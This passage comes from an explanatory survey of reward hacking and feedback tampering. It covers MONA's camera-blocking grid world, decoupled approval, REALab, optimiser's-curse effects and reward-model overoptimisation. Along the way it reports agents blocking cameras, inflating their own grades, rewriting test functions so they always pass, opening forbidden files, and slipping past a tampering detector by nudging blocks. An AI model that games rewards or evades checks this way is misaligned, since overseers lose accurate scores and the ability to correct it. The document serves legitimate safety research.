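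The comparison with the same rater is good evidence that passing later scores back to earlier actions caused the hacking. It doesn't show whether MONA would still produce thorough tests if the rater had no preference for them. The dataset includes a reference solution for each problem, so researchers could test this by replacing the language model rater with a program that checks the expected outputs.

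In the second language-model task, an agent summarised loan applications, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then made decisions from its own summaries. Over five runs with each method, agents trained the ordinary way relied on the hidden nationality, while the MONA agents did about as well as possible without it.

### Blocking the camera

Language-model tasks with many steps were hard to build, so Farquhar and colleagues studied longer plans in a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera on the right points along the bottom row at the hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects the box there.

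The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. It can earn more by pushing one box into the camera's line of sight, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. Even if this takes all 50 steps, the agent earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, while delivering only one box always earns less than 1.

To calculate approval, the researchers first worked out a policy that delivers a single box as intended. They then rated each action by how well that policy would do if it took over afterwards. Moving a box in front of the camera doesn't help this policy deliver its one box, so the move gets no extra approval, even though the ratings include no check for camera tampering.

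With neural networks, ordinary training converged on blocking the camera and MONA training on delivering one box, averaged over ten runs of each. Heath calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These rates confirm the original results, but they aren't an independent replication because Heath didn't retrain the networks at full length. He did rerun a version of the experiment that uses exact calculation instead of a neural network.

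An agent could avoid a hack because training discourages the hack or because the agent never tries it. MONA affects both. Lindner said that rewarding good first steps also leads the agent to explore more from good positions. To separate these effects, Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from a network that already blocked the camera every time. The network stopped hacking and learned to deliver one box in about as many training steps as a new network needed. Three runs gave similar results. Since the network had already used the hack, a lack of exploration can't explain why it stopped.

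This is stronger evidence about incentives than the test-writing result, and it doesn't depend on a language model's unstated preferences. However, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task correctly, which a real overseer would rarely have.

### Lengthening the horizon

MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning are the two ends of a range. In between, a designer can count the immediate rewards for the next M steps and then add approval for what comes after:

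rᴵ(1) + γrᴵ(2) + … + γ^(M−1) rᴵ(M) + rᴬ(M)

Here rᴵ(k) is the immediate reward k steps into the window, rᴬ(M) is the approval for the last action in the window, and γ is the discount factor. The formula gives MONA when M = 1 and ordinary reinforcement learning when M covers the whole task. A low discount factor also shortens the horizon, but it reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, while a window of M steps can give nearby rewards full weight and exclude everything after the cut-off.

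Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon M from 1 to 50 steps in the grid world. With exact approval, the agent behaved as intended at M = 1. As M grew, it began to block the camera when it started from positions where the hack brought extra reward quickly, and eventually it did so from every starting position. If the extra reward arrives 12 steps after the agent leaves the direct route, for example, the detour looks worthwhile with a horizon of 15 steps but not with one of 10.

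Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, because a short one often ends before a box reaches the hole. A longer horizon can also make up for noisy approval, until it is long enough for hacking to begin.

The safe horizon depends on how long the hack takes. In another version of the grid world, the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without learning to hack. Designers of a real system won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

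They also have to decide how much work counts as one step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the model couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He thinks finding that length would require analyzing what the model could do and testing how well overseers judge longer pieces of work.

When M is greater than 1, rewards beyond the cut-off can still affect the agent's choices indirectly. With M = 2, training credits today's action with today's and tomorrow's rewards, but it also trains tomorrow's action on the reward from the day after. That later reward changes what the agent will do tomorrow, which changes which action looks best today. Farquhar and colleagues find this effect hard to predict, though they expect it to be more benign than that of ordinary training.

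A longer horizon doesn't always lead to more reward, as the decision problem with total rewards of 91 and −91 showed. The agent chooses once between path A, which gives rewards of +1, then −10, then +100, and path B, which gives −1, then +10, then −100. Lindner described these rewards to Filan from memory, and they match the totals.

| Steps that count | Value of path A | Value of path B | Path chosen | Total reward |
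|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | A | 91 |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | B | −91 |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | A | 91 |

Filan suggested that such reversals would be unusual in a world where each reward tends to be close to the one before it. Lindner liked the idea, but said his team hadn't found assumptions they were happy with that gave a strong guarantee. So although hacking increased with M in this grid world, and there is a plausible explanation for it, a designer can't assume that every increase in the horizon will have the same effect elsewhere.

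### Follow-up work and current practice

Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks so that hacking would appear and be easy to see. They also built an auction environment in which two language-model agents bid against each other over several rounds. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including telling each other their limits, but eventually bid up to those limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training produced no lasting hack for MONA to prevent, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helped. The researchers attribute this result to the learning setup, which had to update several agents over much longer episodes.

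Lindner acknowledged that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team did in the test-writing experiment. The team had started with more realistic tasks, but the models of the time rarely tried sensible strategies, so reinforcement learning had few to reinforce. By 2025 he expected such experiments to be much easier. In an online discussion that year, Farquhar and colleagues said most of the core team had moved on to other projects and that they hoped others would take up the work.

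Little follow-up work has been published. Heath tested only the grid world. Outsiders would have difficulty repeating the language-model experiments exactly, because Farquhar and colleagues published their prompts and scoring rules but kept some details of the training procedure private.

Other researchers often train agents in ways that MONA would rule out. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives an agent a single reward when its task ends, and trains it to maximise the expected value of that reward. *AttnSR* (2026) adds rewards for intermediate steps, but calculates them partly from the final result and still rewards that result too. An early action can therefore still gain credit from its consequences, including any hack it makes possible.

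The term "process supervision" can make this difference easy to miss. Lindner said that some people had once used it for exactly what MONA does, but that in work on reasoning models it now usually means rewarding individual steps while still maximising the sum of those rewards. Under ordinary training, the test-writing agent received rewards for both steps and still learned to hack.

Some related evidence from language models suggests that adding up rewards is part of the problem. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) covers work on process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning. That work identified summing the scores of future steps as a main cause of hacking, and found much less hacking when training used the lowest future score instead. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, for a sum of 2.0. Adding three padding steps that each score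 0.9 would raise the sum to 4.7 but leave the minimum at 0.2. Unlike MONA, this method still lets later scores affect earlier actions, so an agent could gain by making an early choice that raises the lowest later score.

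## Can training be made safe when actions can corrupt the ratings?

Short-horizon training gives an agent no credit for later ratings, but a single action can corrupt its own rating. In the disk example, the agent might run a command that frees no space and adds 10 to the next score the system records. This is tampering, because the recorded score no longer matches the overseer's judgement. Persuading the overseer is a separate problem, since the recorded score still matches their judgement. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a training method that removes the incentive to tamper if tampering changes all ratings by the same amount.

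### The score the agent sees

Their corrupt-feedback model separates the overseer's rating from the number that reaches the learning algorithm. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action a and asks for a rating of an action k, which may or may not be the same action.
2. The overseer's true approval of k is δ(s, k).
3. The action a leads to a new state s′, in which the recording system may be damaged or altered.
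4. The agent sees the score c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is the corruption function.

Since the corruption depends on s′, it depends on what the agent just did. Uesato and colleagues concentrate on a simple case in which each state adds a fixed amount b(s′) to the score, whichever action the overseer is rating:

score = δ(s, k) + b(s′).

A button that raises the agent's score whenever the agent presses it would have this effect.

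In ordinary approval training, the overseer always rates the action the agent has just taken, so k = a. Suppose the agent can work, which has a true approval of 1, or tamper, which has a true approval of 0. Tampering also adds 10 to any rating given in that step. The agent then receives a score of 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering even though the overseer rated it 0.

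Training already counts only the current step, so shortening the horizon can't remove the incentive to corrupt the ratings. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) proves a related result for rewards between 0 and 1. If tampering always earns 1 and honest work earns at most r, where r is less than 1, then the return from tampering is higher by at least 1 − r at every discount factor, including zero.

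### Rating one action and taking another

One protection is to collect the rating before the agent acts. The agent describes a proposed action in words, the overseer scores it, and the agent then carries it out. Even if the action tampers with the record, its own rating has already arrived. The overseer could also block actions that score too low. Uesato and colleagues call this human-in-the-loop approval and consider it impractical because the agent would have to wait for a person at every step.

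Their alternative, decoupled approval, has a similar effect without the wait. In each state, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them, the overseer rates the other, and training reinforces only the rated action. The overseer can give the rating later, when it is convenient. If the agent tampers, the extra 10 points go to whichever action the overseer happens to be rating:

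| Action taken | Action rated | True approval | Score the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | 1 |
| Tamper | Work | 1 | 11 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 0 | 10 |

If the agent tampers half the time, working gets an average score of (1 + 11) / 2 = 6 and tampering gets (0 + 10) / 2 = 5, which restores the true gap of 1. If the agent tampers 90% of the time, the averages are 10 and 9, so training still favours working.

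### Why the corruption cancels

Uesato and colleagues prove this for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The policy π has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The gradient ∇log π(k | s) is the direction in which to change θ to make action k more likely in state s. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Sample an action a to take and, independently, an action k to rate, both from π.
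3. Take action a, reach state s′, and receive the score d = δ(s, k) + b(s′).
4. Change θ by α × d × ∇log π(k | s), where α is a small step size.

Using the same action for a and k would turn this back into ordinary approval training.

Leaving out the step size, the average change to θ is

E[(δ(s, k) + b(s′)) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)].

The corruption b(s′) depends on the action taken, while the gradient depends on the action rated. The two actions are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. The last factor is zero:

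E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible actions k, whose probabilities always add up to 1. The corruption term therefore disappears, and the average update is the same as it would be with honest scores. In ordinary approval training, the corruption and the gradient both depend on the action taken, so the term doesn't split in this way.

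The result covers the average update, and single updates can be much noisier than they would be without corruption. In the example, scores range from 0 to 11 while the true gap is 1. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy, since policy-gradient training can get stuck even when every score is uncorrupted.

An advantage of the method is that the overseer doesn't have to recognise tampering. Tampering gets a 0 in the example because it does no useful work. But decoupling only removes the extra reward for corrupting the score. If the overseer fails to notice tampering that comes along with good work, training will still reinforce the combination because of the work.

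### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Each new score moves the rated action's estimate part of the way towards that score. When they tried this on a problem with the same numbers as the example above, sampling two actions did not stop the agent from learning to tamper.

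The two samples are independent within a step, but both come from a policy that changes during training. While the agent prefers tampering, it often tampers and often asks for a rating of tampering. Tampering is therefore rated mostly when scores are inflated, and working mostly when they are not, so over many steps tampering ends up with the higher estimate.

The remedy is an importance correction, which divides each update by the probability of choosing that action for rating. If the agent requests ratings of working 10% of the time and of tampering 90% of the time, an update to the estimate for working counts nine times as much as one to the estimate for tampering. On average, both estimates then respond equally to new scores. Uesato and colleagues prove that with this correction, the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval if corruption adds the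 same amount to every rating.

Each method ran 100 times from random starting estimates, and a run counted as a success if the agent favoured working in more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while ordinary approval Q-learning never succeeded. The decoupled policy-gradient method, which doesn't need the correction, succeeded in 95% of runs. In the rest, the agent started with such a strong preference for tampering that it didn't explore enough to learn to favour working.

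Uesato and colleagues then generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruptions larger than the real rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true return of the policy that supplied the approval. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded on all 1,000 problems, while ordinary approval training succeeded on 35%.

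### When tampering raises only its own rating

All of these tests used corruption that adds the same amount to every rating. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, perhaps because the command searches the log for its own name and changes the score beside it. The rating of working is then always 1. The rating of tampering is 10 if the agent tampered on that step and 0 if it didn't, so it averages 10p if the agent tampers with probability p.

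| How often the agent tampers | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 |

Decoupled training reinforces tampering whenever the agent tampers more than 10% of the time. Tampering then keeps increasing, because more tampering raises the average score for tampering. Below 10%, training makes tampering rarer. The same method can therefore produce an honest agent or a tampering one, depending on how often the agent tampers at the start.

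Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suspect that decoupled approval can still work if the agent rarely chooses them, but leave a proof to future work. In this example, the probability of tampering must be below the true gap in approval divided by the size of the corruption. If tampering added 1,000 points instead of 10, the agent would have to tamper less than 0.1% of the time. Decoupling is still better than ordinary approval training, which reinforces tampering however rarely the agent tries it, but it gives little protection against an agent that can write any score.

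### Why some assumption is unavoidable

No training method can cope with every possible kind of corruption. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents that learn from rewards between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot can't tell from its rewards alone whether the shower is really that good.

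Suppose the robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.2 for baking cakes. These rewards fit at least two possible worlds:

| | Reward the robot sees | True reward if the sensor is right | True reward in the mirror world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In the mirror world, every true reward is 1 minus its value in the other world, but a faulty sensor makes the robot see the same numbers in both worlds. The robot cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in each.

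If the agent always stands in the shower, it loses nothing in one world but 0.8 per step in the other. If it splits its time equally, it loses 0.4 per step in both. No policy can guarantee a loss below 0.4, which is half of the largest possible loss. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if any reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent.

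Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can do almost as badly as possible even if it knows its rewards may be corrupt and treats them as evidence about the true rewards. This can happen even when only a few states are corrupt, because the agent has no way to learn which ones they are.

One proposed solution is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen might learn that standing in the shower is worthless. Suppose at most q states corrupt the feedback the agent receives there. The agent can then learn the true reward of a state if it gets feedback about that state from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two of them must give correct feedback and the agent can go with the majority.

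Decoupling alone doesn't overcome the impossibility result, since all the sources could be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues also assume that feedback is corrupt in only a limited number of places. Uesato and colleagues allow corruption everywhere but assume it adds the same amount to every rating.

### The REALab experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested more complicated forms of corruption in a simulated 3D world. *REALab* (2020) describes the platform, which the researchers built to study agents that can interfere with their own feedback. The world stores each feedback score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next score, while moving the other corrupts every score from then on.

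In the main task, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a door is worth 10. The agent opens the door by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues simulated the overseer with a neural network that had learned the task from secure rewards. It rated actions by how much they would help collect apples and made no attempt to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The results were:

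| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average points from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

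The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate. The results are averages over only two training runs per method, but tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for every method except standard reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20%.

Most of the fall in tampering came from switching from standard reinforcement learning to approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained on ordinary approval didn't go looking for the blocks. They collected apples until they came across a block, threw it to get a high score, and went back to collecting apples. Short-horizon training may therefore be enough when the agent has no chance to tamper on the way to its goal. Uesato and colleagues expect this to be less likely when each action is a high-level instruction,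 because one instruction could set off a long series of smaller steps that includes tampering.

The researchers also tried penalising tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, subtracted a penalty from the reward based on the estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that probability went above 50%. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each one slightly. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

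A second task gave little further evidence for decoupling. All the approval-trained agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupled training, but this time the simulated overseer had used privileged information about the true scores to learn to avoid tampering.

The result on the main task is encouraging because decoupling helped even though the task probably breaks the proof's assumption that corruption is the same for every rating. Uesato and colleagues list REALab among the settings where that assumption may not hold. However, the simulated overseer could accurately rate any action, including actions the agent never took, and training used roughly 100 million steps.

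### Rating actions that nobody took

A human overseer would find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they would have to judge an action that may never happen and imagine the situation it would have led to, instead of looking at what the agent did. Farquhar and colleagues found that reward hacking returned when approval was based on trials in which a frozen copy of the agent played out the rest of the task, which might otherwise have made the judgment easier.

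Even if the overseer can imagine the action, the method recovers only what they think of it. In the disk example, decoupled training would remove any points the agent added by editing the log, but it would still reinforce the glowing report, which the overseer sincerely rates highest.

### From decoupled ratings to protected records

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) applied the argument to language models. It describes decoupling as a "particularly pure version" of feedback on a model's steps, and argues that penalties can only address tampering that people can detect. Its experiments compared feedback on the steps of maths problems with feedback on the final answers, so they didn't test whether step-by-step feedback prevents tampering.

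Africa and Ting trained two small open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own work. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In news summarisation, the average self-grade exceeded the measured accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the grade was the reward, and by about 0.55 when it wasn't.

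Using the models' own grades as the reward therefore caused much of the inflation, but the models also overrated their summaries when the grades didn't affect the reward. In that condition, they showed little or no inflation on arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, where right answers are clear. Africa and Ting replaced the self-grade with a trustworthy score, which is simpler than rating one action and taking another. They also warn that a model that understands its situation might inflate its grades anyway, for example to influence whether its developers deploy it.

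Tampering is now a practical concern for agents that write and run code, since the program that scores them may be in a folder they can edit. In experiments from *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model can rewrite the function that tests its code, replacing the real checks with print statements that always pass. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that agents that modify their own software can carry such changes into later versions, so the damage may build up.

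One response is to prevent the agent from tampering with the score. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, found that attempts to tamper with the evaluation program were common and that locking the program eliminated them. Locking is simpler than decoupled approval and doesn't need ratings of imaginary actions, but it only works if the designers find and block every way the agent could tamper with the score.

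*Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) goes further by controlling every route through which the agent can act. A separate process signs a record of each command, network request and attempt to open a forbidden file. A program with no network connection then calculates the reward from this record and the final state of the task. Before releasing a task, Ghosh checks that honest solutions score 1 and that a set of scripted cheats score 0.

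In one task, Claude models had to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secrets. They opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, and a check of the final state alone would have missed these violations. When the instructions repeated the rule at the relevant step, the models opened a forbidden file in 0 of 24 attempts.

These records work well for requirements that a program can check, such as which files an agent opened. For human approval, a signed record could show that the overseer gave a 7, but the overseer would still have to decide whether the work deserved it.

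## How does noise in the ratings change which action is chosen?

Even if nobody tampers with a rating, the same overseer might have given a different one on another day. In the disk example, ratings of DELETE average 4, which is its true value, but a single rating could easily be 1 or 7. This noise slows training that averages many ratings, but the training still moves the agent toward better actions. An agent that instead compares a few ratings and picks the highest-rated action will tend to choose one that the overseer happened to overrate.

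### Averaging ratings and picking the highest

Policy-gradient training averages ratings over many small updates. Suppose the overseer's rating of action k in state s is δ(s, k) + ε, where ε is a random error that averages zero for every action. As before, ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes action k more likely. The average update is

E[(δ(s, k) + ε) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[ε ∇log π(k | s)].

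For each action, the rating errors average to zero, so the last term is zero and the average update is the same as with perfect ratings, even though DELETE has noisier ratings than ARCHIVE. (By a similar argument, a corruption that adds the same amount to every rating doesn't change the average update in decoupled training.) But noise makes each update less reliable, so training needs more of them. Averaging n ratings divides the standard deviation of the error by √n, so halving that standard deviation takes four times as many ratings.

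Suppose the agent gets one rating of each action and takes the action with the highest rating. To isolate the effect of noise, this calculation leaves out the glowing report. It also leaves out ASK, which almost never gets the highest rating. If the errors are normally distributed, DELETE's rating minus ARCHIVE's has an average of 4 − 5 = −1 and a standard deviation of √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. DELETE therefore gets the higher rating about 38% of the time, although it is the worse action. With nine ratings of each action averaged, this falls to about 17%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 27 ratings of each.

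The winning rating is also too high on average. When each action is rated once, the winning rating averages 5.8, but the chosen action is worth only 4.6 on average. This happens even though neither action's ratings are biased, because an action is more likely to win when the error in its rating is positive.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. The proof is short. Let V be an action's rating and μ its true value. The winning rating is at least as high as the rating of the best action, so

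E[V of the winner] ≥ E[V of the best action] = μ of the best action ≥ E[μ of the winner].

If noise can make the wrong action win, the winner's rating is strictly higher on average than its true value.

The disappointment grows with the number of options, because it becomes more likely that one of them has an extreme error. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about the result, quotes figures for equally good options: the average disappointment is about 0.85 standard deviations of the error with three options and about two with 30.

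The effect weakens as the options' true values get further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures for three options in a correction to their paper. Gaps and disappointments are measured in standard deviations of the error.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
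| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a simulation error, the original paper had given a disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1.

Suppose the agent in the disk example can delete the files in 20 different ways, each with a true value of 4 and ratings as noisy as DELETE's. The highest of the 20 ratings averages 9.6. ARCHIVE's ratings rarely go above 7, so an agent that takes the highest rating will almost never choose it. The user loses only 1 point of true value, but anyone who judged the agent by its ratings would think its choices were worth more than twice their true value.

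### Shrinking the noisy ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each rating as evidence about an action's true value, and to combine it with what one would have expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of actions like these are normally distributed with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the noise in an action's ratings has standard deviation σ, the best estimate of its true value after one rating is

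estimate = 3 + w × (rating − 3), where w = 2² / (2² + σ²).

The noisier the rating, the smaller the weight w and the more the estimate shrinks towards 3.

| Action | Rating | Noise (σ) | Weight (w) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DELETE | 7 | 3 | 0.31 | 4.2 |
| ARCHIVE | 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| GLOWING REPORT | 7 | 1 | 0.80 | 6.2 |

DELETE's rating is 2 points higher than ARCHIVE's, but after shrinkage ARCHIVE comes out ahead.

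Shrinkage doesn't stop the agent from choosing the glowing report, because the formula treats all error as noise. The overseer rates the report consistently, so the formula counts a rating of 7 as good evidence. If the agent averages many ratings of the report, the average stays at 7 and the estimate moves back up towards it. Noise occasionally protects the user, because ARCHIVE outscores the report about 8% of the time on single ratings, but this almost never happens when the agent averages nine.

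If every action has the same noise and the same expected value beforehand, shrinkage lowers the agent's expectations without changing its choice. A comment on the blog post gives an example with unequal noise, in which ten boxes are each labelled with an estimate of how many coins they hold. One label reads 50 and is reliable. The other nine are unreliable, and the highest reads 60. Those nine boxes actually hold 45 coins each, so the box labelled 50 is the better choice.

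Other commenters asked where the prior expectations should come from, which can change which action the agent chooses. In the disk example, if the true values had a standard deviation above about 2.65 instead of 2, DELETE would still beat ARCHIVE after shrinkage. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, points out that Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the true values as draws from a shared distribution, which it can estimate from the ratings. An overseer who had rated hundreds of disk-cleaning actions, some several times, would have enough data to estimate both the spread of true values and the noise, but for an unfamiliar kind of action the agent would have to guess them.

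### When a small gap in the ratings matters a lot

Noise does the most damage when ratings are close together but the stakes are high. One of Christiano's remedies for the bridge with a 1% chance of collapsing was to make Hugh's ratings reflect the stakes. But on a scale from 0 to 1, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the rating for waiting can be at most 0.01 higher. Suppose Hugh gives waiting 0.995, and Arthur's estimates of the two expected ratings each have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Arthur will then cross about 49% of the time. If the error comes from noise in single ratings, reducing this to 5% would take more than 2,000 ratings of each action.

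A wider rating scale would help. If a fatal crossing scores −100, the expected rating of crossing falls to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. The expected rating of waiting is now higher by about 1, ten times the standard deviation of the error. The choice then depends mainly on how well Arthur estimates the chance of a collapse. Christiano's other remedy, rating by what Arthur knew, also creates a large gap, because Hugh can give a low rating to crossing an unchecked bridge even if it turns out to be safe.

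### Noisy approval in the grid world

Farquhar and colleagues tested inaccurate approval in Camera Dropbox, the grid world where an agent can earn extra reward by blocking a camera. To simulate an overseer with poor foresight, they added normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation ε to the exact approval scores. Since each step lowers the reward by only 0.01, even an ε of 0.1 can easily hide the difference between a step towards the hole and a step away from it.

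A longer optimisation horizon made up for some of this noise, probably because the agent could learn more from the actual reward for delivering a box and depended less on the overseer's forecast. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. But when ε was 0.9, the agent was worse at avoiding hacking than an agent with no approval. Random errors had probably given high ratings to some of the moves that led to blocking the camera.

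Farquhar and colleagues built the errors into a fixed approval function, so the agent would have met the same error each time it reached the same situation. By the definitions used here, these errors were biases that varied at random between situations, so more training wouldn't have averaged them out. The experiment is more like training on a flawed model of the overseer than training with an overseer whose ratings change with their mood.

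### Optimising against a learned reward model

The reward models used in RLHF also have fixed errors, because any mistakes a reward model has learned stay the same while developers use it to train the chatbot.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score.

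As optimisation continued, the true score (the one from the large model) first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the original and optimised models, which is zero if they give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gain in true score was approximately

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

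reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at d = α/β. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping early.

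Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the true scores and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected true score follows the same shrinkage formula as in the disk example, so a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true score. Some of the optimisation is wasted on noise, but further optimisation never makes the answers worse on average.

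That changes if the worse actions have noisier ratings. Suppose someone picks ARCHIVE or DELETE at random and reveals only its rating:

| Rating | Chance that it belongs to ARCHIVE | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 4.4 |
| 9 | less than 1% | 4.0 |

A very high rating here indicates a bad action, because only DELETE's ratings vary enough to produce one. Both actions' ratings are still correct on average.

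Bias can produce the same pattern. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers. It gives answer A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but their scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's normal answers, the correlation between score and quality is about 0.88, so the scores would look reliable in a test. But C, the worst answer, has the highest score. With best-of-n sampling, the average quality works out as follows:

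| Answers generated (n) | Chance that C wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Increasing n at first mainly replaces B with A. Further increases mostly give C more chances to appear.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Optimisation can also fail when errors are independent of quality but extreme errors are common enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores that are the sum of a true value and an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as they get larger.

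Suppose the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty on KL divergence then lets the best policy reach any true value, however high. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score but are no better than the original model. The penalty doesn't rule these policies out, because they can be arbitrarily close to that model.

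Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, but occasionally gives an answer whose score has an enormous error. If 1% of its answers score 1,000, they add about 10 to the average score. If 0.1% score 10,000, they add the same amount. When the errors are heavy-tailed, the original model already produces such answers often enough that making them slightly more common adds very little KL divergence.

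Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of texts with two open reward models to check whether the scores had heavy tails. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random text were ambiguous. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. However, the reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably not the case for real reward models.

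A reward with an upper limit would prevent this kind of failure. Hugh's scale from 0 to 1 has one, but it also made the danger of the bridge hard to see. In principle, a scale with a maximum of 1 and no minimum could avoid both problems. An extreme error could then only make an action look too bad, so the agent might avoid some good actions but couldn't get an enormous score for a bad one.

### How much more data helps

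Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, used to train the reward model. They found that it grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

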